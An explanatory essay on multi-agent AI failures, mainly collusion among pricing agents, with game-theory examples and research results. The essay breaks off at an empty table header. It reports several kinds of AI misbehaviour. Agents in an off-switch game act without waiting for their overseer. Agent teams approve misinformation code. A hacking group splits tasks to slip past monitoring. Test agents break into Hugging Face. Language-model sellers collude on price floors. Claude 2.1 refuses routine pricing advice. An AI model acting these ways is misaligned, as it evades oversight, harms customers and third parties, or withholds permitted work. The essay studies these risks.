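# Collusion, externalities and unfair allocation among interacting AI agents, and whether existing institutions can deal with them

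## What can go wrong between AI agents that each do what their users want?

A multi-agent problem is a bad result of the way several AI agents interact, and it can occur even when no single agent is at fault. AI agents are systems that pursue a task over many steps, taking actions such as buying goods, setting prices or running code. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, found that groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle, though such groups were still rare.

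Most AI safety research has dealt with the simpler case of one system and one human. It usually aims for single-agent alignment, or getting an AI system to do what its principal wants. The AI researcher Andrew Critch distinguishes a system that tries to do this from one that succeeds. Other writers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean AI that is good for people in general. The narrow sense is more useful here because an agent can fully satisfy its principal and still leave other people worse off.

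### One or many humans, one or many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020) classify the ways people delegate work to AI first by the number of humans, then by the number of AI systems, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. An institution counts as one human if it is organised well enough to act as one. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
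|---|---|---|
| **One human** | Single/single: a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight | Single/multi: a firm runs a team of coding agents |
| **Several humans** | Multi/single: a city's residents share one traffic-control system | Multi/multi: buyers and sellers each send an agent to the same marketplace |

Single-agent alignment concerns one person delegating to one AI system. Critch and Krueger argue that this arrangement will not last long. Once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and rivals to build their own systems. This is easy to accept now that companies sell the same few models to the public.

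It is harder to say whether this matters. On the optimistic view, people whose individual systems behave well will solve the remaining problems by ordinary means, as governments did in 1987 when they agreed to stop producing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. On the pessimistic view, the better precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms together threw the US stock market into chaos. Critch and Krueger do not claim to know which view is right, and they recommend preparing for the pessimistic one. They were worried about human extinction, but their reasoning applies equally to smaller harms.

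*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the bottom right cell. After an earthquake, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company must deliver medical aid together. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Even if each agent were perfectly aligned with its principal, the agents would still bring these disagreements to the negotiation.

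### Two faithful agents and a bad dinner

Principals can end up with a result that they all dislike even when their goals are modest. Hammond and colleagues mention an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Suppose that Anna and Ben each have such an assistant and both want to eat out on Friday. Each agent can book one table or as many as it can get. The first number is how good the evening is for Anna, and the second is how good it is for Ben.

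| | Ben's agent books one | Ben's agent grabs many |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's agent books one** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anna's agent grabs many** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben's agent books one table, Anna gets 3 if her agent also books one and 4 if it grabs many. If Ben's agent grabs many, Anna gets 1 if her agent books one and 2 if it grabs many. Grabbing is better for Anna either way, so an agent that serves her faithfully will grab. The same is true for Ben, so they end up with 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both agents had booked one table.

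This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to the researchers Flood and Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists to follow.

The outcome in which both agents grab is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. If Anna's agent went back to one booking, she would drop from 2 to 1. Moving from 2 each to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The equilibrium is therefore not on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes for which no such improvement is possible.

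Neither agent has misread an instruction, and a more obedient agent would do the same. A promise would not help much, since each side gains by breaking it. Changing the payoffs would help. If grabbing cost its user a deposit worth more than one point, booking a single table would become the better choice whatever the other agent did. The payoffs would also change if Anna cared about Ben's evening and her agent knew it, which is one reason people dispute whether to call such cases failures of alignment.

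### Collusion, externalities and unfair allocation

The restaurants do not appear in the table, but they lose money on every late cancellation. This loss is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Navigation apps create another when they send commuters down a quiet street, where the residents get the noise.

Suppose that Anna and Ben own rival shops, and that "grabbing" means cutting the price to win the other's customers. The payoffs are the same, but the outcome that is bad for the shops is now ordinary competition, which benefits their customers. If the shops keep prices up and earn 3 each, they are colluding, which means that parties who should compete or act independently are coordinating at the expense of others. Two petrol stations on the same road can collude without communicating if each keeps its price high because it knows the other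 would match any cut within the hour. Cooperation is therefore not good in itself, and making agents more cooperative in general could make collusion worse. Researchers have put language models in the position of the sellers.

The remaining problem is unfair allocation. Allocation is the division of goods, money, access or risk among people, and it can be unfair without being wasteful. The outcome that gives Anna 4 and Ben 1 lies on the Pareto frontier, because no change could help Ben without making Anna worse off. Similarly, one of two tenants in identical flats might pay more rent because a cheaper agent negotiated their lease. Hammond and colleagues discuss this as "agentic inequality". They expect it to grow if agents perform better with more computation at the time of use, since richer principals could then pay for a stronger negotiator.

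### Where these fit in a wider map of failures

Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together to achieve it. In conflict, agents' goals differ but overlap, and they end up off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one of them could have done better without making another worse off. Wars and lawsuits are examples. Collusion is cooperation between agents that should not be cooperating.

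An experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model, illustrates miscoordination. Researchers trained one copy on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules that called for pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Such failures should become rarer as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may well get worse, because they result from incentives, and more capable agents are better at following those.

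Of the problems defined above, only collusion has its own category in the taxonomy. An externality counts as conflict if the harmed outsiders count as parties, as when fishing fleets empty a lake they all depend on. If only the agents' own principals count, the outcome can look perfectly efficient. Unfair allocation fits worst. An outcome on the frontier is not conflict by this definition, however lopsided it is, so a system could avoid every failure in the taxonomy and still treat some people badly. Hammond and colleagues deal with unfair allocation separately, under ethics.

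The same survey lists seven risk factors, overlapping conditions that make the failures more likely:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another does not
- network effects, where a small change in the links between agents alters how the whole group behaves
- selection pressures, where training or the market favours agents with undesirable habits
- destabilising dynamics, where agents adapt to one another in feedback loops
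- commitment and trust, where agents cannot make credible promises, or can make threats that are all too credible
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that no member has
- multi-agent security, where links between agents give attackers new ways in

### Why safe members may not make a safe group

Testing each agent alone can miss problems that arise when agents interact. Researchers say a safety property fails to compose when every agent in a group has it but the group does not.

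The clearest proof concerns corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) starts from an older model with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for approval, or switch itself off. Acting is worth *u* to both of them, but only the human knows *u*. Switching off is worth zero. If the agent waits, the human can block the action when *u* is negative, so an uncertain agent has good reason to wait. The model also allows for human error with a parameter β, which is larger when the human's choices are more erratic. If the agent's estimate of *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the agent waits exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, which means it is unsure enough of its own judgement and trusts the human's enough.

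Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. A firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent, and a marketing manager with a kill switch for both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a variance of 1, and β is also 1. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with agent 1's first.

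| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With agent 2 off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. Agent 2 does the same when agent 1 is off, so each is corrigible alone. With both on, agent 1 does better by acting, whether agent 2 acts (−0.10 against −0.18) or waits (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2's best reply is to act as well. In the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both launch without asking, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited. They launch because waiting would leave the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

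If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that are each corrigible alone remain corrigible together, because the value the other agent adds doesn't affect how an agent's own options compare. Small departures from that sum can break the result. Agrawal and colleagues say that they found the failure across many other ways of combining the values and call it the norm, though they leave most of those plots for a longer version. The advertising example is close to the threshold, since even a lone agent with these numbers would stop waiting at a mean of 0.5. It also depends on the manager making mistakes. A manager who always chose the best option could only benefit from having more options, so the agents would lose nothing by waiting. The model covers only two agents that act simultaneously, cannot communicate and answer to one overseer. It proves that the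 failure can happen but gives no estimate of how often it does.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example with two principals, which is closer to the cases that matter here. Two nations' agents detect the same cyberthreat. If both wait for human approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts at once, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Unlike the game between Anna's and Ben's agents, this one has two equilibria, since waiting is the best reply to waiting and acting is the best reply to acting. Which one the agents reach depends on what each expects of the other, so a believable assurance that the other will wait would help here.

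*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from working language models. The researchers gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Ten tasks involved writing business proposals in situations modelled on US enforcement cases, such as raising a regional bank's profits, which one real lender had done through discriminatory loans. Two involved building software, a news recommender and a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, teams did better on the business goal but worse on "ethics", which for the proposals meant adherence to the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. The single agent scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, partly because it refused more often. With refusals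 excluded, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams lower.

The transcripts suggest why. When a manager agent split up the work, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections ignored the ethics of the overall task. Agents that raised concerns by email got no reply, and the other agents then stopped emailing them. In one software run, a reviewing agent approved code that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

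The gap depends on the model and the task. With the newer Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.483 to 0.045 for the proposals and from 0.154 to 0.007 for the sepsis system, but stayed at 0.142 for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models. The teams also worked for one client towards one goal (the single/multi cell of the grid), so the study cannot show what happens when principals compete. It does show an externality, in which a client gets more of what it asked for while borrowers, patients or readers are left worse off.

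Real incidents support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents. This got the work past Anthropic's monitoring. Anderson also discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, some of which cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. That case is weaker evidence about well-behaved agents, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and used models with reduced refusals, and the agents that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

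### What institutions do about the same problems among people

People and firms have long colluded, harmed third parties and struck unfair bargains, and societies have built institutions in response. Competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices or share out customers, and lets authorities fine those who do. Courts make people pay for harm they cause, usually when they failed to take reasonable care, and enforce contracts. Regulators can act before harm occurs by capping pollution, licensing banks or banning lenders from discriminating by race. All of this depends on finding a person or firm that made an agreement, took too little care or broke a rule. That can be difficult even when only one AI agent is involved because, as Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025, there was little case law on what users and developers ought to expect an agent to do.

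## How can pricing agents keep prices high without agreeing to?

Two petrol stations engage in tacit collusion when they keep their prices high because each would match the other's cuts. The result is a supracompetitive price, meaning one above what competition would produce. Human sellers can do this, at least when there are very few of them. Pricing agents can watch their rivals constantly and respond within minutes, and they can also reach high prices without any threat.

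### The threat of a price war

Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price, the price a single seller would choose, they earn a total profit of π per period and each gets π/*n*. A seller that cuts its price by a cent takes every customer and earns almost π, but only until the others notice. Suppose they respond in the next period by cutting their prices to cost and keeping them there, so no seller makes a profit from then on.

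Whether the cut pays depends on how much the seller values later profits. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what one euro of profit in the next period is worth today. Keeping the price high is worth

π/*n* + δπ/*n* + δ²π/*n* + … = (π/*n*) / (1 − δ),

while cutting it is worth π. The high price therefore holds if (π/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

δ must be at least 0.5 with two sellers, 0.67 with three and 0.875 with eight. The condition gets harder to meet as sellers join because each has a smaller share to lose. The threat is also credible, since a seller whose rivals are all selling at cost can't gain by charging any other price.

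A period here is the time that rivals take to respond, so faster repricing brings δ closer to 1. Take sellers who value a euro of profit next year at only 80 cents today:

| How often sellers reprice | δ per period | Most sellers for which the high price holds |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.8 | 5 |
| Once a month | 0.982 | 54 |
| Once a day | 0.9994 | About 1,600 |

Eight sellers would fail the test if they repriced once a year but pass it easily if they repriced every month. The calculation does not imply that 1,600 shops will collude. It assumes that every seller sees every price cut at once, which is reasonable for prices on a website but not for private discounts. It also shows only that a high price can last. Selling at cost is also an equilibrium, as is any price in between, so sellers who never talk to each other must still settle on the same price.

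### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can do this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each cell holds the profit, now and later, that the program expects from charging a certain price in a certain situation. After every period, the program updates one cell:

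new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the next situation),

where α sets the speed of learning. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less as time went on.

In the main experiment, two sellers offered slightly different products that each cost 1 to make. The Nash equilibrium price for a single round was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each program could choose from 15 prices, stored only the last pair of prices, and had a δ of 0.95. It had no information about demand and could not communicate with its rival.

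Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the "profit gain", (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit), which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. The gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings, and 85% in the setting they studied most closely. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Early laboratory experiments almost never found tacit collusion among four or more human sellers, though later ones were more mixed.

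High profits alone don't prove collusion, because a program might have failed to discover that undercutting pays. Two results suggest that these programs hadn't just failed to learn. Their profit gain fell to 16% when δ was 0.35, which is below the theoretical threshold of about 0.4 for this market, where the products differ. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a price cut, also made only small gains.

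The more direct test forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

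The programs learned a short punishment followed by a gradual return to high prices. None of them learned the permanent price war in the derivation above, which would have worked badly for them because a random experiment by either program would eventually have set it off.

### The objection that learning is too slow

In a typical setting the programs needed 850,000 periods to finish learning, which would take eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued in a 2022 critique, cited in Cao and Hu's *LLM Collusion* (2026), that no firm plans on such a timescale and that the firms would also have to coordinate implicitly on which algorithm to use. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), most experiments on algorithmic collusion rely on Q-learning, but there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real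 pricing.

The collusion is also somewhat fragile. When Calvano and colleagues let another seller enter and leave the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and undercutting was often profitable. In other simulations, high prices may not come from punishment. Abada and Lambin's learning agents reached supracompetitive prices when their ability to explore was limited, even though they kept too little information about the past to punish undercutting.

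Calvano and colleagues partly answer the concern that learning takes too long. Profits began to rise long before learning finished, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. To test how well this training would carry over, they paired trained programs with new rivals. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old rival. The gain then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. At five minutes a period, that could still mean months of low prices, compared with eight years for the original training.

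Algorithms other than Q-learning can also keep prices high. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) tested neural-network learners in the same two-seller market and found an average price of 1.65, about 12% above the competitive price but less than halfway to the monopoly price. Language models don't have to learn from scratch, and GPT-4 agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reached nearly collusive prices in only about 100 periods.

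The 2020 experiment shows that punishment strategies can arise without anybody designing them, but I would not use it to predict what a shop's pricing software will do next year.

### High prices without threats

Even if a regulator could remove every threat from pricing software, prices could still stay high, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved for markets with two sellers.

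Their result concerns "no-regret" learners. A seller's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always charging the single price that was best in hindsight. A no-regret learner guarantees that this difference, averaged over all periods, shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does. It seems like software an honest competitor should use, and when both sellers use one of the common types, prices fall to the competitive level.

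Prices can stay high when only one of two sellers uses a no-regret learner. Suppose customers will pay up to 1, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller makes the whole sale. Seller A uses a no-regret learner, while seller B ignores A and picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 every day. If A charges *p*, it wins with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. A's best price is therefore 0.5, which earns 0.25, and its learner settles there. B wins on the days when its price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

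B can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. It can charge close to 1 about 37% of the time and otherwise spread its prices between 0.37 and 1, so that A earns about the same from any price in that range. A small adjustment then leads A's learner to choose prices near the top of the range. Each seller earns about 1/*e*, or 0.37, so buyers pay about 74% of the monopoly price.

Each seller's strategy is a reasonable response to the other's. A could win every sale by charging less than 0.37, but it would earn no more than it does by winning only on the days when B is expensive. If B steadily undercut A, A's learner would lower its prices too. For learners that meet a stricter version of the no-regret condition, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that the two strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if either seller can switch to a program that makes threats.

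The figure of 0.74 comes from numerical calculations with up to 200 possible prices. The general proof guarantees the random seller only about 1% of monopoly revenue. The model assumes that customers buy the same total amount at any price up to 1, and that each seller can see how the other sets its prices. The result still holds in a market where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, as long as customers are sensitive enough to price.

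Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, and B never rewards or punishes anyone. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* uses it for any outcome with prices above the competitive level, though it acknowledges the case for separating the two. The distinction doesn't change what buyers pay, but it matters to anyone drafting a rule, because a ban on threats wouldn't cover either seller's software and existing law mainly targets agreements.

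### One model advising both sellers

High prices can also come from correlated behaviour, in which many agents make the same choice because they share a model, a prompt or a situation. Cao and Hu study two sellers who take pricing advice from the same language model. The profits in one version of their market are as follows, with seller 1's listed first:

| | Seller 2 charges high | Seller 2 charges low |
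|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges high** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Seller 1 charges low** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other seller does, the low price earns 0.5 more.

The language model has a hidden leaning, towards high prices with probability θ and towards low prices otherwise. Both sellers get advice based on the same leaning, but the model's output is partly random, so each piece of advice matches the leaning with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call "output fidelity". The provider periodically retrains the model on the sellers' results. If sellers who charged high prices earned more on average than those who charged low ones, θ goes up.

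When θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85, a seller advised to charge the high price has a rival with the same advice 74.5% of the time, so it earns 0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5, or about 2.62, on average. A seller advised to charge the low price earns 0.745 × 2 + 0.255 × 3.5, or about 2.38. High prices look more profitable, so retraining makes the model recommend them more often. When ρ = 0.7, the sellers' advice differs more often and low prices look more profitable, earning about 2.63 compared with 2.37 for high prices.

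The change comes at ρ = ½(1 + √((2 − *r*)/*r*)), where *r* measures how profitable the high price is. In this market *r* is 1.5, so the threshold is about 0.789. Below the threshold, the model always ends up recommending low prices, but above it the outcome depends on where the model starts. At ρ = 0.85, θ tends towards 0.846 if it starts above 0.154 and towards zero if it starts lower.

Luck matters less when the provider retrains on more data at once. In simulations that started from θ = 0.5, retraining after every round led to high prices in 3 of 20 runs, while retraining after every 64 rounds led to them in all 20. Ordinary business practice may therefore make high prices more likely. Firms that want consistent advice turn down the randomness in a model's answers, which raises ρ, and providers retrain large models infrequently because it is expensive.

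The mechanism depends on a mistake in retraining, which credits the high price with profits that arose because the rival had received the same advice. A seller who ignored the advice and charged the low price would still gain 0.5. Cao and Hu assume that sellers generally follow the model, since checking every recommendation would defeat the purpose of automating the job. Occasional overrides have the same effect as lowering ρ.

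It is harder to accept that a provider would learn enough about its customers' profits to retrain in this way. Cao and Hu point out that several providers collect user data by default, and that when a seller keeps following the advice, this suggests that it works. But they don't measure θ or ρ for any real model, and their sellers ask for advice without supplying any sales history. Two sellers that gave the model different data might well get different answers.

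A shared model could also weaken competition without retraining. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* analyses firms that use algorithms to predict what each customer will pay. If the firms train on similar data or start from similar models, their predictions become correlated and consumers are worse off. When customers are very sensitive to price, firms have a reason to accept less accurate predictions for closer coordination.

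This suggests that making the advice less alike could lower prices, though it would do nothing about learned threats. In a June 2026 revision of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu conclude that using different providers, adding noise to recommendations or following them less closely would push prices towards the competitive level.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour of the kind it would produce. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software arrived.

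Comparing stations with and without these changes would not be enough, because a station might adopt software in response to local conditions that also affect its margin, such as a new competitor across the road. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument. They relied on the part of a station's adoption that followed from its brand's decisions, which are less likely to reflect the circumstances of any one station.

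In a working-paper version, Assad and colleagues found that adopting algorithmic pricing raised margins by 9% on average, but only for stations that had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted it but rose by 28% when both did. A station that had been making 8 cents a litre would then make a little over 10, so the pump price would rise by far less than 28%.

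If the software had only helped stations to predict demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Both rivals had to adopt it, which suggests that the increase came from how their prices interacted. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, nevertheless write only that adoption "may have softened competition".

Their caution is reasonable, because several mechanisms could produce the same margins. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or they might have reached high prices without threats. Clark and Ershov also discuss a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common third party, here the software vendor. These mechanisms are hard to distinguish using price data. Even a quick response to a rival's price cut might be a punishment, ordinary competition or a reaction to a fall in fuel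 costs.

Differences in how quickly sellers can change prices may also explain high prices in some markets. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) examined the five largest online sellers of allergy medicines in the United States. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The fastest sellers reacted quickly to price changes by the slower ones, and sellers with different pricing technology charged different prices. A weekly seller has little reason to cut its price if an hourly rival will undercut it the same day, so it may keep its price high without intending to collude. This explanation fits the petrol results less well, because petrol margins did not rise when only one of two stations had the software.

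To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know which program each station used, what data it received and how it would have responded to price cuts that never happened. Calvano and colleagues could test responses to price cuts because they had access to the programs. The petrol study also concerns software from before the spread of language models. Cao and Hu report that Alibaba now uses a language model to recommend prices to sellers on Xianyu, one of its marketplaces. That is close to the arrangement in their theory, but researchers would need the platform's own records to determine whether the shared advice has raised prices.

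## Do language-model agents collude when they share a market?

Several groups have run market experiments with language models as the sellers. Unlike in a real market, researchers can record everything these sellers read and write, and can replay any moment with one thing changed. The agents often kept prices above the competitive level or tried to, but some models rejected every invitation to collude, and others accepted and then undercut their partners.

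### Two prompts for a pricing agent

The most thorough of these experiments is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, in which Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. They released it in January 2024 and later added a test with a newer model. They used the same market that Calvano and colleagues used for their learning programs, with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92.

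Each run lasted 300 periods. Before setting a price, each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written itself in the previous period, since the model had no other memory between calls. Fish and colleagues did not tell the agents how customers would respond to prices, or that the rival firm used software. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and their instructions did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

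The researchers chose GPT-4 after testing five models of the time, each as the only seller in a market. Only GPT-4 ever found the most profitable price, and it did so in all three of its trials. Claude 2.1 failed two trials by refusing to recommend prices, in one case because its advice "could potentially manipulate prices".

The researchers compared two prompts that a shopkeeper might write without thinking about competition law. In both, they told the agent that its top priority was the user's long-run profit and that it should explore different strategies. The "profit prompt" added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting prompt" allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

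Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. Over the last 50 periods, firms with the undercutting prompt charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive price and the monopoly price. Firms with the profit prompt charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and together they earned nearly as much as a monopolist could.

The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit prompt whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more, they answered yes all 20 times. The wording seems to have changed which strategies the agents considered. A regulator who read the two prompts would struggle to guess that one was much worse for customers. Asking the model would not help either, since ChatGPT's answer to the researchers was that it would not lead a user to collude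 with other sellers.

Prices stayed high when demand changed randomly, when the products differed in quality, and when the firms used different prompts. In the last case, however, the firm with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. Firms that try out different instructions might therefore drift towards lower prices, at least for a while.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, and each firm earned an average of 27.19 per period, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. On Calvano and colleagues' scale, that is a profit gain of 43%, about half what their learning programs reached. The newer model still kept prices high, but it profited less than GPT-4 had. In a follow-up paper, the researchers found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in several Claude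 and Gemini models.

### Price wars in the agents' notes

The agents occasionally mentioned the threat of a price war in their plans. Of about 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

The reasons a model writes down may not drive its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they do. They went back to an early period of a finished run, erased the agent's notes, inserted a single sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", and let the agent choose its price again. Across 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The old notes were erased in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The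 effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it came from one sentence in one period.

The agents also responded to each other's prices, though weakly. With the profit prompt, if one firm charged 10 cents less, the other charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and about half of any change in a firm's price carried over to the period after that. These estimates imply that if one firm permanently cut its price by 10 cents, its rival would eventually cut its own by about 2 cents with the profit prompt and about a third of a cent with the undercutting prompt.

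Fish and colleagues call this pattern consistent with rewards and punishments. But such a mild punishment would hardly deter a seller that had worked out its consequences. Calvano and colleagues' programs punished price cuts much more harshly. The language models may have kept prices up because they expected a harsher response than they would have faced. The average could also include a few severe price wars, so deterrence may have played a role in some runs.

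Another test suggests that the agents weren't calculating very carefully. Calvano and colleagues' programs lost most of their extra profit when they gave future profits little weight. Fish and colleagues reworded the undercutting prompt to tell the agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. The new prompt didn't specify how strong the preference was, so the agents could reasonably have treated it as slight. Even so, they may have been following common business advice to avoid price wars, whether or not it applied. The researchers leave open what in a model's training produces such a habit. If the agents do avoid price wars out of habit, adding sellers might not weaken that habit as much as it would weaken a calculated threat.

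### Bidders who hold back

Buyers can collude against a seller in a similar way. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. If the bidders compete, each should offer the full value and make no profit.

When the prompt reminded the agents that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, and the seller got about 77% of it. When the prompt instead reminded them that higher bids are more likely to win, each bidder's average profit fell to 0.6%, and the seller got almost all of the value. Each prompt was run only 12 times, but the difference is large, and it shows that language-model agents can compete almost perfectly when given the right instructions.

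### When the sellers can talk

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and competed to sell it, each trying to maximise its own profit. When researchers let them communicate over a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

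Anthropic describes both results as collusion. The agreed price floors almost certainly are, but the matching prices are harder to interpret, because competing sellers of identical products also end up with identical prices, though close to cost. Anthropic does not report the prices the agents charged, how many games it ran, or whether groups of eight sellers behaved like groups of three. Eight human sellers rarely keep prices high without talking, so it would be notable if eight agents did.

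Anthropic links the collusion to how alike the agents are, which can remove the usual rivalry between them. But correlated behaviour can also produce a price war instead of a cartel. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same study, the agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their earnings.

### A year of running vending machines

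The longest tests use Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages in all. According to its instructions, it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

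In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a seller can win most sales by undercutting the others slightly. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that in the July 2026 games, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which model ran each machine, because the agents had human pseudonyms.

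The results differ a great deal from one set of models to the next:

| Date (2026) | Sellers | Games | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
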